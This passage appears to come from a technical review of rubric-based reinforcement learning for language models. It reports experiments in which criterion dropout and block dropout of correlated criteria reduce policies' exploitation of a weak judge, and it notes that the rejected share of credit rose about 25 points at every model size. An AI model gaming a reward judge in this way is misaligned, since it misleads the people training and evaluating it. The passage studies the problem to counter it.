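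| 1.7B, HealthBench-Hard | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, ResearchQA | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, ResearchQA | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, ResearchQA | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. On ResearchQA, the 8B policy's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with 50 percent dropout. The peaks were similar.

Yang and colleagues ran most settings only once. The exception was 50 percent dropout with the 4B policy on medicine, which scored 26.2 in the first run and 23.1 in the second, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The small gains on HealthBench-Hard could therefore be due to chance, but the 7-point gain for the 8B policy on ResearchQA is harder to attribute to chance.

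By the end of training, policies trained with and without dropout differed most on criteria that require substance. With 50 percent dropout, the 8B policy met 44 percent of the criteria on awareness of the patient's context, compared with 31 percent without dropout. For scientific comparisons, it met 56 percent with dropout and 42 percent without. Scores for communication in medicine hardly differed.

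Judge error explains much of the decline. The weak judge accepted nearly the same share of criteria with and without dropout, but the stronger judge confirmed more of them when dropout was used. A trade-off in the task cannot explain the whole decline, because the same policies had scored higher on the same test prompts earlier in training. Missing criteria are also unlikely to explain why dropout helps, because dropout makes the rubric at each step less complete.

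In the chat experiment by Xia and colleagues, 50 percent dropout reached a late average of 69.54, compared with 67.41 for the ordinary reward and 72.46 for FRDA. Nobody has yet combined the two methods, which address different problems: FRDA equalizes the influence of dimensions, and dropout makes shortcuts less dependable.

### Why near-duplicates have to drop out together

Dropout does little if another criterion keeps rewarding the same behaviour. Suppose three criteria always receive the same verdict. If each is dropped independently with probability one half, all three are dropped together only one time in eight. If they are dropped as a block with the same probability, the behaviour goes unrewarded half of the time. For $r$ such criteria and a dropout probability of $f$, the behaviour goes unrewarded with probability $f^r$ under independent dropout and $f$ under block dropout.

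Yang and colleagues form blocks before training by comparing the wording of the criteria. A language model turns each criterion into a vector, and two criteria share a block if the cosine similarity of their vectors is at least 0.62. In one medical rubric, three criteria about why an elbow injury mainly affects young children form a block with a fourth that requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity".

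Block dropout makes the reward for a repeated requirement less reliable, but the requirement still counts several times whenever its block remains. The weighting methods described earlier address this double counting.

Block dropout, which removes correlated criteria together, raised the stronger judge's scores by 0.8 to 2.8 points over independent dropout across three model sizes and two subjects. The largest gain is doubtful because it comes from one pair of runs (25.9 against 23.1), and in the other pair in that setting independent dropout scored higher, by 26.2 to 25.1. Gains in all six reported comparisons still suggest a modest benefit. They may partly reflect stronger dropout, since removing correlated criteria together takes away more of the variation in reward.

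### A shortage of dimensions remains untested

None of these experiments varied the number of dimensions available for representing the criteria, so they don't show how much of the loss comes from overlapping directions. In the mathematics experiment, accuracy suffered with only two criteria, even though a program computed both rewards without any hidden state. The rubric judges did not need to hold all their scores in one hidden state.

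Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. With the weak judge, the share of new credit that the panel rejected began near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points at all three sizes. Larger policies were just as prone to exploiting the judge, so there is no sign that limited policy capacity was responsible. The experiment did not test the scorer's capacity, because it used the same judge throughout.

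The policy's own representation could also affect which criteria lose. In the superposition traps described earlier, an agent avoids a better option because its current representation mixes up features that occur together in that option. A policy might similarly fail to discover responses that are both complete and concise, but none of these studies examined the policy's hidden states for this.

To test the scorer, researchers could replace the judge with multi-attribute reward models that share training data and criteria but have final states of different widths. They would train one policy against each model and have independent experts grade the results. If grades on criteria with overlapping directions fell only under the narrow models, the likely cause would be too few dimensions. If those grades fell at every width, the cause would have to be the weights, the rubric, other scoring errors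 or the task.
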